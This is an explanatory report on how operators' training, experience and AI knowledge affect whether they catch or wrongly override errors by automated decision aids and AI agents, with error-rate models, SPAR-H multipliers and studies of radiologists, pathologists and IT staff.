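# Operator Knowledge and Safety: How Training and Experience Affect Decisions Made with Automated Systems

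## What does an operator of an automated system need to know?

Automated systems fly airliners for most of a journey, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and diagnose faults in power stations and chemical plants. Most of them still have an operator, a person who runs the system, supervises it or acts on its output, and who can intervene. Employers and regulators rely on the operator to notice when the system is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to guard against risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the operator's work as a loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, intervening if necessary, and then watching the effect of the intervention.

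An operator at a chemical plant might oversee a reactor that gives off heat. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel to carry the heat away. Suppose the temperature reading starts to climb. The plant has a decision aid, an automated system that gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Its screen shows a diagnosis, that the valve on the cooling line has stuck, and a recommendation to open the bypass. The operator has a few minutes to decide. If the valve has stuck, opening the bypass will restore the cooling. But the reading would climb in the same way if the temperature sensor had drifted upwards, and then the extra water would chill a reactor that wasn't too hot. The reaction would slow, and unreacted material would build up in the vessel and might later react all at once.

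*AutoGraph* (2025), a framework for digital nuclear control rooms, links fault diagnosis to a database of procedures. The operator identifies the fault and decides to act, and the software retrieves the matching procedure. *OperAItor* (2026) applies AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out steps, to faults in chemical plants. According to the paper, an agent may identify the fault correctly and still recommend an action that hastens a protective trip, the automatic shutdown of the equipment. The operator therefore needs to judge both the diagnosis and the safety of the recommended action.

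### Four kinds of knowledge

Domain experience is skill and practice in the task itself, with or without automation. An operator who has it will check the cooling-water flow. If the valve has stuck, the flow stays flat even when the controller calls for more cooling. If the sensor has drifted, the controller opens a healthy valve and the flow rises. System experience is time spent working with one particular automated system, including any failures seen. An operator who has used this decision aid for a year may remember two earlier nights when it displayed the same diagnosis and the fault was actually in a sensor. AI knowledge is an understanding of how AI systems in general work and fail. For instance, a model trained on past faults may misidentify a new fault as one of the old ones, sometimes with high stated confidence. Awareness of one's own limits means knowing which of these judgements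 one isn't equipped to make, and phoning the shift supervisor in time.

A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge and lack another. A veteran operator who arrived last week from a plant without a decision aid can read the reactor well but doesn't know when the aid tends to fail. A data scientist on secondment understands the model but couldn't tell a stuck valve from a drifted sensor. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer is typically either a domain expert or someone trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues propose dividing the work among several people, for example a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for gradual changes in the AI's performance. That is sensible when there is time to consult, but an operator who has only a few minutes to act at night must rely on what they already know.

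The nuclear industry uses a related distinction, set out in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide *Recruitment, Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG 75, 2022). The guide separates general plant experience, which a person can gather at several plants, from plant familiarity, the detailed knowledge of one plant that comes only from daily work there. General experience appears to last long after someone leaves the job, but familiarity fades quickly once regular work stops. Control-room operators need familiarity most, because they must recall details in the time a decision allows. Plant familiarity differs somewhat from system experience, since a person may know the plant thoroughly and still know nothing about software installed last month. If memory for the software fades in the same way, though, an operator returning from six months'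 leave may have lost much of it.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, counts awareness of one's own limits as part of competence. It says competent people appreciate the limits of their knowledge, experience and resources and are willing to point them out. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and generative AI, argues that people who misjudge their own abilities hand over tasks that need human judgement and keep routine ones that a machine could do, and that better descriptive knowledge of AI is not enough to prevent this.

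The knowledge listed above helps only if the operator decides to use it. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) emphasizes vigilance, a disposition to ask whether a claim deserves checking. Without it, even a person who understands AI well accepts the claim without applying that understanding. The argument concerns people learning science, but it applies reasonably well to the control room, where an operator who can interpret the flow meter still has to look at it.

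### Training, experience and competence

Training is what someone teaches the operator, experience is what the operator encounters on the job, and competence is what the operator can do when tested. Employers may be tempted to treat training and experience as substitutes for competence because they can count them in hours and years. Suppose the control-room operator has taken a two-day course on the decision aid, with a slide about sensor drift, and has since worked four hundred shifts on which the aid was right every time. Nobody will know whether this operator would catch a false valve diagnosis until an instructor stages one in a simulator or a real one occurs.

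Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines competence in *What is competence?* as the combination of a person's training, skills, experience and knowledge with the ability to apply them safely. HSE adds in *Why is competence important?* that training is "not sufficient on its own" and that people need practice to consolidate what they have learned. HSE also wants competence schemes to take account of infrequent tasks, upsets and emergencies. For an operator who uses a decision aid, that ought to include situations in which the aid is wrong.

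The IAEA uses the word "qualification" for a formal statement, following an assessment or audit, that a person is competent to fill a position, and it asks employers to reassess competence periodically. It gives three to four years as the typical experience for a control-room operator, with at least two at a nuclear plant and six months at the site concerned or a similar one. But it tells employers to give more weight to the quality of the experience than to the number of years. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow because years are easier to verify than quality.

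Knowing about AI is also different from using it well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, separates what people know about AI from what they do when its output contains a claim, such as checking the source or noticing that support is missing. It also cites a workplace assessment in which realistic scenarios revealed practical ability that generic tests had missed.

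### Relying too much, too little and about right

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence of them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

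Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a control-room operator opens a reactor's bypass on the system's advice but the only fault is a bad sensor. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver did not compensate for the failure. According to Kahn and colleagues, he had been watching a film and ignoring alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

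Complacency means checking an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants. It can go on for months without causing an accident. In the weeks before that crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in a Model X and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was too comfortable and too absorbed in emails and calls to notice them.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is rejecting automated advice that one should have followed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* and illustrated it with a commute. A driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late will probably dismiss the mistake. If a navigation system had made the same mistake, many drivers would be reluctant to use it again.

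Calibrated reliance means relying on a system in proportion to how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. A control-room operator might accept an aid's valve diagnoses during steady running, when they have a long record of being right, and check every one during start-up, when they do not. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an aid but not have time to use it. Lee and See also say that trust has poor resolution when large changes in what the automation can do produce only small changes in trust, as when an operator feels "fairly sure" of the aid in every situation.

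### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow it or reject it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance: the valve has stuck, and the bypass restores cooling | Under-reliance: the valve has stuck, the operator suspects the sensor, and the reactor overheats |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the sensor has drifted, and the bypass chills the reactor | Correct rejection: the sensor has drifted, and the operator leaves the bypass shut |

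When an aid shows no alert, it is in effect advising that all is well. An operator who accepts that advice when it is wrong makes an omission error, which belongs in the same cell of the table as a commission error. If advice has two parts, such as a diagnosis and a repair, each part should be classified separately, because it may be right to accept the diagnosis but reject the repair.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement with the aid is a poor measure of good reliance. If the aid is right in 95 cases out of 100, an operator who accepts every answer will also be right 95 times, which looks excellent, but will catch none of the five errors.

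We can tell whether advice changed an operator's decision only if we know what the operator thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that begins with the person's own first answer. If that answer was right and the advice wrong, the person either keeps it (correct self-reliance) or gives it up (over-reliance). If the first answer was wrong and the advice right, changing it is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. However, a control-room aid may display its diagnosis before the operator has formed any view, leaving no first answer to compare. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) adds a middle category for advice about as good as the person's own answer.

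The table classifies decisions by their outcomes, whereas calibrated reliance depends on how likely the advice is to be right. An operator may have good reason to think a piece of advice is 99% likely to be right, follow it, and still turn out to be wrong. This case goes in the over-reliance cell, but it is weak evidence that the operator relied on the system badly. A long run of such cases would be much better evidence.

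### Poor knowledge as a risk factor

Calling poor operator knowledge a risk factor means that it raises the probability of harm. It need not be the only cause, and harm need not follow. Suppose that well-prepared and poorly prepared operators each face 1,000 wrong diagnoses from an automated aid, and that the well-prepared group misses 50 while the poorly prepared group misses 150. Poor preparation has tripled the probability of a miss, but the poorly prepared operators still caught 850 errors, and the well-prepared operators missed some too. A miss may also injure no one, because a relief valve or an automatic shutdown may stop the sequence. Kahn and colleagues similarly treat automation bias as something that makes catastrophe more likely without always producing it, and Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

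Those invented figures would change with the conditions the operator works under. If the screen does not display the cooling-water flow, the veteran has little information to apply domain experience to and may do no better than the newcomer. Experience would also help less if forty alarms went off at once, or if the operator had thirty seconds to decide instead of ten minutes. An operator who sees the error but needs a manager's permission to overrule the aid may still act too late. Gaube and colleagues list the preconditions: the relevant information must be available, and the operator must notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act, and have a workable action to take. Training can help operators notice and interpret information and intervene skillfully, but it cannot supply a reading that the screen does not show.

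Kahn and colleagues group the influences on automation bias into the user, the technical design and the organisation, and add that time limits, workload and stress can increase or reduce the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, likewise traced it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) to an interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics. HSE similarly says that inadequate management of competence "contributed" to the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant and BP's Texas City refinery. An investigator who finds a badly trained operator near the end of a chain of events should therefore look for other contributors too.

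### Operators of AI agents

Operators now include people who supervise AI agents on long tasks. If the plant replaces its decision aid with an agent that works through a recovery by itself for an hour, adjusting flows, reading the results and choosing the next step, the operator no longer has a single diagnosis to weigh. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once the chains of actions grow long and complex. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk and reversibility of the action, along with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Organisations could then relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, although a good record also tempts people to stop checking.

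The errors a supervisor can catch depend on the supervisor's role. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several roles, including setting the goal, approving the plan, monitoring, intervening during the work and inspecting the result, and each comes with different information and a different workload. Someone who approves the plan "restore cooling, then resume the feed" cannot catch a wrong valve number in the ninth command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can see independently what is happening in the loop, understand the work and stay focused on it. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents.

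All four kinds of knowledge still matter here, though some become harder to acquire. Domain experience helps the supervisor place a checkpoint just before the irreversible step. System experience builds up more slowly because the supervisor sees fewer of the individual actions, and it may go out of date when the system's behaviour changes. Awareness of one's own limits now includes noticing when one no longer understands what the agent is doing. If an operator can no longer explain, forty minutes into the recovery, why the agent has shut off the feed pump, the operator should pause the agent and find out.

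## How can the effect of operator knowledge on safety be measured?

A useful measure of a training course has to count both the system errors that operators miss afterwards and the correct advice they reject. An operator who has learned to doubt a decision aid may catch more of its errors, but will also reject some advice that was right.

### The combined error rate

Suppose a decision has only two options, for example whether a cooling valve has stuck or a temperature sensor has drifted. The decision aid picks one, and the operator either accepts it or overrides it. Three quantities determine how often the final decision is wrong:

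- e, the share of cases in which the system is wrong
- c, the share of the system's errors that the operator catches
- o, the share of the system's correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides

The final decision can go wrong in two ways. The system may be wrong and the operator may miss the error, which happens in a share e(1 − c) of cases. Or the system may be right and the operator may override it, which happens in a share (1 − e)o. No case can fall under both, so the error rate of operator and system together, E, is the sum:

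E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

In an invented example, an aid is wrong 5% of the time (e = 0.05). Before training, its operators catch 40% of its errors (c = 0.4) and wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs (o = 0.01). Over 10,000 cases, the aid makes 500 errors, of which the operators catch 200 and miss 300. They also override 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs. That makes 395 wrong decisions, so E = 0.0395.

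After training, the operators catch 80% of the errors, twice as many as before, but override 5% of the correct outputs. They miss 100 errors and override 475 correct outputs, so their wrong decisions increase to 575 and E rises to 0.0575. This is worse than having no operator, because accepting every output would have produced 500 wrong decisions.

Training lowers the error rate when the extra errors caught outnumber the extra correct outputs overridden. If Δc is the rise in c and Δo the rise in o, the condition is:

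eΔc > (1 − e)Δo

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, so the course does harm. The aid gives 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so each extra percentage point of wrong overrides cancels 19 extra points of errors caught. The course would have broken even if o had risen to only about 3.1%.

So far the two mistakes count as equally bad, which they seldom are. A radiologist who overrides a correct "no cancer" reading puts a healthy patient through another scan, whereas one who accepts a wrong "no cancer" reading may leave a tumour to grow. Let M be the cost of a missed error and W the cost of a wrong override. Training then pays when:

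M × eΔc > W × (1 − e)Δo

In the example, this holds when a missed error is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a wrong override. A hospital might well accept that ratio for "no cancer" readings. For "cancer" readings, a wrong override is the worse mistake because it means missing a cancer, so an analyst should do separate calculations for the two kinds of reading. At the chemical plant, it is hard to say which mistake is worse, because either could cause a violent reaction.

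When there are more than two options, c should count only the errors that the operator corrects, because an operator can spot an error and still choose a wrong alternative. For example, the operator may rightly reject the valve diagnosis but then blame the pump when the fault is in the sensor.

### What changes as systems become more accurate

The same course can improve safety with a poor aid and reduce it with a good one. Only the aid's error rate changes in the table; the operators' behaviour is fixed, with the same c and o as in the example.

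| Aid's error rate (e) | E before training | E after training | Training pays if M/W is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0690 | 0.0650 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.0395 | 0.0575 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0159 | 0.0515 | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0106 | 0.0502 | 99.9 |

If a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm, the course stops helping when the aid's error rate drops below about 9%. At 1%, even the untrained operators add more errors than they remove. A plant with an excellent aid may still need its operators, because the few failures that remain may be the ones with the worst consequences, and a missed error could then do hundreds of times as much harm as a wrong override. But as the aid improves, operators can make fewer wrong overrides before they do more harm than good. If the harms are equal and the aid errs once in 1,000 cases, an operator who catches 40% of its errors breaks even by overriding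 about one correct output in 2,500.

People may also behave differently when errors become rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label data for AI systems missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one study, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in that study, because a majority vote cannot help when most voters miss the target.

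If the same thing happens to people who supervise a decision aid, both c and o will fall as the aid improves. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a catch rate from a simulator session full of faults will hold in a control room where the aid fails twice a year. Measuring c on the job is slow when failures are that rare, and a test with planted errors must contain enough of them to give a usable estimate.

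### Measuring the two rates in people

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers a formula that helps explain what determines c and o. It starts with what the person would have decided alone and assumes that people who already agree with the system don't change their minds. A person then catches an error only by having the right answer beforehand and keeping it against the system's advice. So c is the probability of having the right answer, multiplied by the probability of keeping it. Likewise, o is the probability of starting with the wrong answer, multiplied by the probability of rejecting the correct advice. This distinction is useful for planning a course, because lessons on reactor chemistry should make the right answer more likely, while a warning about automation bias should mainly affect whether operators keep it.

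The paper uses 10 datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks that include diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The system was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the system was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people then adopted the system's answer only 34% of the time. In 13% of cases the person was right at first and the system was wrong, and people then kept their own answer 80% of the time. These averages imply that c was about 0.45 and o about 0.18, which makes E about 0.27, compared with 0.23 for the system alone. This is a rough calculation from pooled figures, and in some datasets people with advice did better than the system alone.

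Berger and colleagues compared giving people the system's advice with having a person and the system judge each case independently, then having a second person settle any disagreement. The second person rejected the system's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice, but sided with its correct answers 71% of the time, compared with 34%. Using a second person was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, even though it let more of the system's errors through. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and a control room with only minutes to decide may not have one available.

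Professionals can wrongly override a system more often than lay people do. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made decisions about teaching. When the AI showed only its answer and was right, tutors were still wrong 20.6% of the time and lay participants 13.4%. The groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors probably did worse because they rejected good advice. A study that counted only the AI errors people caught would have missed this. Researchers should report c as a share of the system's errors and o as a share of its correct outputs. The choice of denominator also matters in reading the West Point study of military cadets.

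Some researchers count only the cases in which advice made someone's judgement worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The rate at which experts gave up a correct first judgement after wrong advice was about 7%. This measure isolates the AI's influence because it leaves out cases that the expert would have got wrong anyway. Those cases also matter for safety, since the patient gets a wrong result either way. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, so a count alone would have understated the harm.

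### Better discrimination or more suspicion?

A rise in c may mean that operators have become better at telling good advice from bad, or that they have become more suspicious of all advice. Signal detection theory can separate the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight, treating inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal the overseer has to detect.

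Imagine that each piece of advice leaves the operator with some amount of doubt. Wrong advice produces more doubt on average, but the amounts vary and the two bell curves overlap, because some correct advice looks odd and some wrong advice looks fine. The operator overrides the advice whenever the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Its usual symbol is c, but k avoids confusion with the catch rate. Both follow from the rates already defined:

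d′ = z(c) − z(o)

k = −½[z(c) + z(o)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A high k means the operator overrides only when doubt is strong. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance with the same two parts: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and the willingness to act on the difference.

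In the worked example, the operators' sensitivity rose from 2.07 to 2.49, so the course taught them something. But k fell from 1.29 to 0.40, so they also needed much less doubt before overriding. The table compares this course with two others they might have taken.

| | c | o | d′ | k | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.01 | 2.07 | 1.29 | 0.040 |
| After the course in the example | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 | 0.058 |
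| After a course that teaches only suspicion | 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.07 | 0.19 | 0.114 |
| After a course that teaches the same discrimination and the best threshold | 0.52 | 0.008 | 2.49 | 1.18 | 0.031 |

The best threshold depends on how often the aid is wrong and what each mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing how well people work with AI, give a formula for it. If only the costs of the two mistakes matter, the operator should override when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with wrong advice as with correct advice, where:

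β = (1 − e)/e × W/M

If both kinds of error are equally bad and the aid is wrong 5% of the time, β is 19. Operators with the better discrimination could have lowered E to 0.031 by using that threshold. They would have caught only about half of the aid's errors but made fewer wrong decisions than before the course. All of the harm in the example came from the lower threshold. An instructor might have prevented it by telling the operators how rarely the aid is wrong and giving them practice with advice that looks strange but is correct.

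Peh and colleagues point out that a test which scores only the errors found rewards suspicion, because an operator who rejected everything would get full marks. They recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and also scoring wrong corrections. Small tests cause another problem, because an operator who catches all ten planted errors has a catch rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual fix is to add a half to the number caught and one to the number planted, which gives 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

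Knowledge of the task may improve sensitivity without correcting the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants who saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time accepted a theme on less evidence than those who worked alone, although accuracy did not differ significantly. People with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. These results are only suggestive for control rooms, because the participants were lay people solving puzzles and the threshold concerned the theme rather than the AI's advice. Still, they give employers a reason to measure the threshold separately instead of expecting technical knowledge to correct it.

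### Training as a performance shaping factor

Nuclear engineers usually estimate this effect with human reliability analysis, which gives the probability that a person will fail at a given task. The analyst starts with a basic error probability and multiplies it by performance shaping factors, which account for conditions such as training or stress that make errors more or less likely. Engineers can then include human failures in a plant's risk model alongside failed pumps and valves.

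The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method, SPAR-H, has eight of these factors. Its basic error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as working out why a temperature is rising, and 0.001 for an action, such as operating a switch. The multipliers for experience and training are:

| Experience and training | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 3 |
| Nominal | 1 | 1 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.5 |

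The SPAR-H manual defines the low level as less than six months of experience or training.

Suppose a new operator has to diagnose a rising reactor temperature under high stress, which has a multiplier of 2. The error probability is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2, or 200 failures in 1,000 such events. It would be 0.02 (20 failures) with nominal training and 0.01 (10 failures) with high training. On these numbers, raising a novice to nominal training prevents 180 failures, and going from nominal to high training prevents only 10 more.

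A bad display can outweigh good training. SPAR-H multiplies the basic probability of a diagnosis error by 50 when information on the display is missing or misleading, raising it from 0.01 to 0.5. High training halves that to 0.25, which is still well above the 0.1 for a poorly trained operator with an adequate display and ordinary stress.

When an analyst applies SPAR-H to decision aids, the choice of category for wrong advice matters more than any of the training multipliers. An operator with nominal training would miss 1% of the aid's errors if noticing them counts as an ordinary diagnosis, but half of them if wrong advice counts as a misleading display. The figures from Berger and colleagues imply that people missed about 55%, although the tasks were very different from running a reactor. The analyst would still need a separate estimate of wrong overrides.

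Another established method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams published in 1988, multiplies the probability of error by at most 3 for operator inexperience. A basic probability of 0.01 would rise to at most 0.03, compared with 0.1 for a diagnosis in SPAR-H. HEART has a separate multiplier of up to 17 for unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but rare or new. This multiplier would arguably apply the first time a trusted aid gives an operator a wrong diagnosis.

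### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced the multipliers to their sources, mainly a 1983 handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP accounts for experience by varying the effect of stress. In its tables for action tasks, heavy stress multiplies the error probability by 5 for skilled workers and by 10 for novices, while very low stress affects both equally. The SPAR-H developers based their training multipliers on these differences. Since SPAR-H has a separate multiplier for stress, an analyst who applies both may count part of the same effect twice.

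The training effect also grew between THERP and SPAR-H. In the THERP figures that Boring and Blackman cite, novices make at most about twice as many errors as skilled workers under the same conditions. In SPAR-H, the error probability with low training is 20 times that with high training for diagnosis, and 6 times for action. SPAR-H's developers originally used a multiplier of 10 for both kinds of task when training and experience were low. They later used expert judgement to reduce the multiplier for action to 3, to correct values they thought too pessimistic.

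The 1995 version rated training and experience separately. An experienced operator with poor training received a multiplier of 5, and an inexperienced operator with good training received a multiplier of 1, so good training counted for more than long experience. The current version, from 2005, uses a single scale for both, so it has no obvious rating for an experienced operator who has never been properly trained on the new decision aid.

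Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and may not multiply as SPAR-H requires. Low training, extreme stress and a highly complex task have multipliers of 10, 5 and 5, which would turn a basic probability of 0.01 into an impossible 2.5. SPAR-H has a correction formula that keeps the result below 1, but this doesn't show that the factors combine in this way. Boring and Blackman leave that question to further empirical study and say that the approach does not guarantee valid estimates. They advise analysts to check their results against plant history, other analyses and the views of people who understand the work. The multipliers are reasonable for a first ranking of risks, but they are too uncertain to predict how many errors a particular training course would prevent. To find that out, an employer should measure both the errors caught and the correct outputs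 overridden, before and after the course.

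## Do experienced professionals catch more of the system's errors than novices?

In experiments with medical images, experienced readers usually catch more of a decision aid's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. In one mammography experiment, radiologists with about 11 years of practice misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The pattern is less consistent outside medicine. In one study of pilots, the experienced ones made more omission errors, and in an IT department, the longest-serving staff gained nothing from a tool that was usually right. The results probably differ because the aids made different kinds of error, some much easier to check than others, and because some aids were wrong far more often.

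### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists used the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), in which categories 1 and 2 mean that the findings are benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

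The radiologists fell into three groups. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), gives the size of each group. *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, a trade news report from Diagnostic Imaging, gives the average time members of each group had spent reading mammograms.

| Readers | Number | Time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
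|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but wrong suggestions still lowered their accuracy by 37 percentage points. Going from 5 to 13 months of practice raised this resistance by only five points. Most of the improvement must come between 13 months and 11 years, but the experiment can't show when. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that put the category too high, a mistake that may send a healthy woman for further tests. Their average bias score for these suggestions was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for the very experienced.

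The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so the experienced readers caught more errors without rejecting more good advice. In the set of 40 images, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply a combined error rate of about 38% for the inexperienced group, 36% for the moderately experienced and 29% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced readers did better than the 30% error rate that would have come from accepting every suggestion, and only by about one percentage point. The inexperienced readers corrected 20% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 20% of the right ones, so they seem to have been barely able to tell the two apart, although some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category.

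The experiment's main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody read the images without suggestions. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If novices would have graded half of the images correctly on their own (an invented figure), wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, not 60. It is also unclear whether the very experienced readers more often had the right answer initially or were more willing to keep it. Willingness probably played some part, because the inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

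*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. It also describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. A simulated aid that is wrong 30% of the time is useful for studying what people do when an aid fails, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a real aid improves screening.

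### False alarms and misleading risk estimates

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to check brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that may burst. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were certified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. Each read 20 scans twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

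Without the software, the residents were certain in 19 of their 30 ratings that the places it had falsely marked contained no aneurysm. With the software, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The certified radiologists went from 18 certain ratings to 14, which was not a statistically significant change, and the neuroradiologists stayed at 19.

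But the residents also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the other two groups already found at least 94% on their own. A hospital might reasonably accept some unnecessary scans in return, and Kim and colleagues report that the readers overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm is worse than raising a false alarm. Novices' tendency to follow wrong advice is therefore not enough reason to keep an aid from them.

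With three readers in each group, one unusual reader could account for much of the difference. The experiment also did not test whether the neuroradiologists would miss aneurysms that the software overlooked. They read the scans 23% faster with the software, and could miss such aneurysms if they saved that time by looking less closely at unmarked vessels. Readers said that the software encouraged complacency. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so an expert can recognise an error and still act on it.

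Differences can appear within a training programme too. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They read descriptions of 15 invented patients, generated with ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were badly wrong.

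The junior residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The senior residents' accuracy barely changed, falling from 90.7% to 89.3%. When a patient had cancer and the estimate was misleading, the juniors were right 48% of the time and the seniors 96%. The seniors' median confidence in the estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. This is fairly direct evidence that the seniors could tell good advice from bad. However, the juniors were also weaker at the task itself. Even with a right estimate, they put only 44% of the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group.

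### Experienced people who reject good advice

Experienced people may follow wrong advice less often simply because they follow all advice less often. In an experiment on estimating tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues scored how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it fully. The average was 0.51. Each step up a four-level scale of professional experience was associated with a score 0.06 lower, which puts a pathologist with over 15 years about 0.18 below one with under five. Only 2 of the 28 participants had under five years, so the result mostly compares mid-career and senior staff. The score does not distinguish good advice from bad, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced people may underuse an accurate system.

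Allen and Choudhury studied this possibility in the IT department of a large Indian technology company in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*. The company had built a tool that reads a request for help, suggests matching procedures from a library of 7,000 and carries out the one the worker picks. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but the workers did not know this. The experiment's 154 volunteers had up to 15 years of IT experience. Each received eight requests, usually four problems that each had to be solved twice, once by hand and once with the tool.

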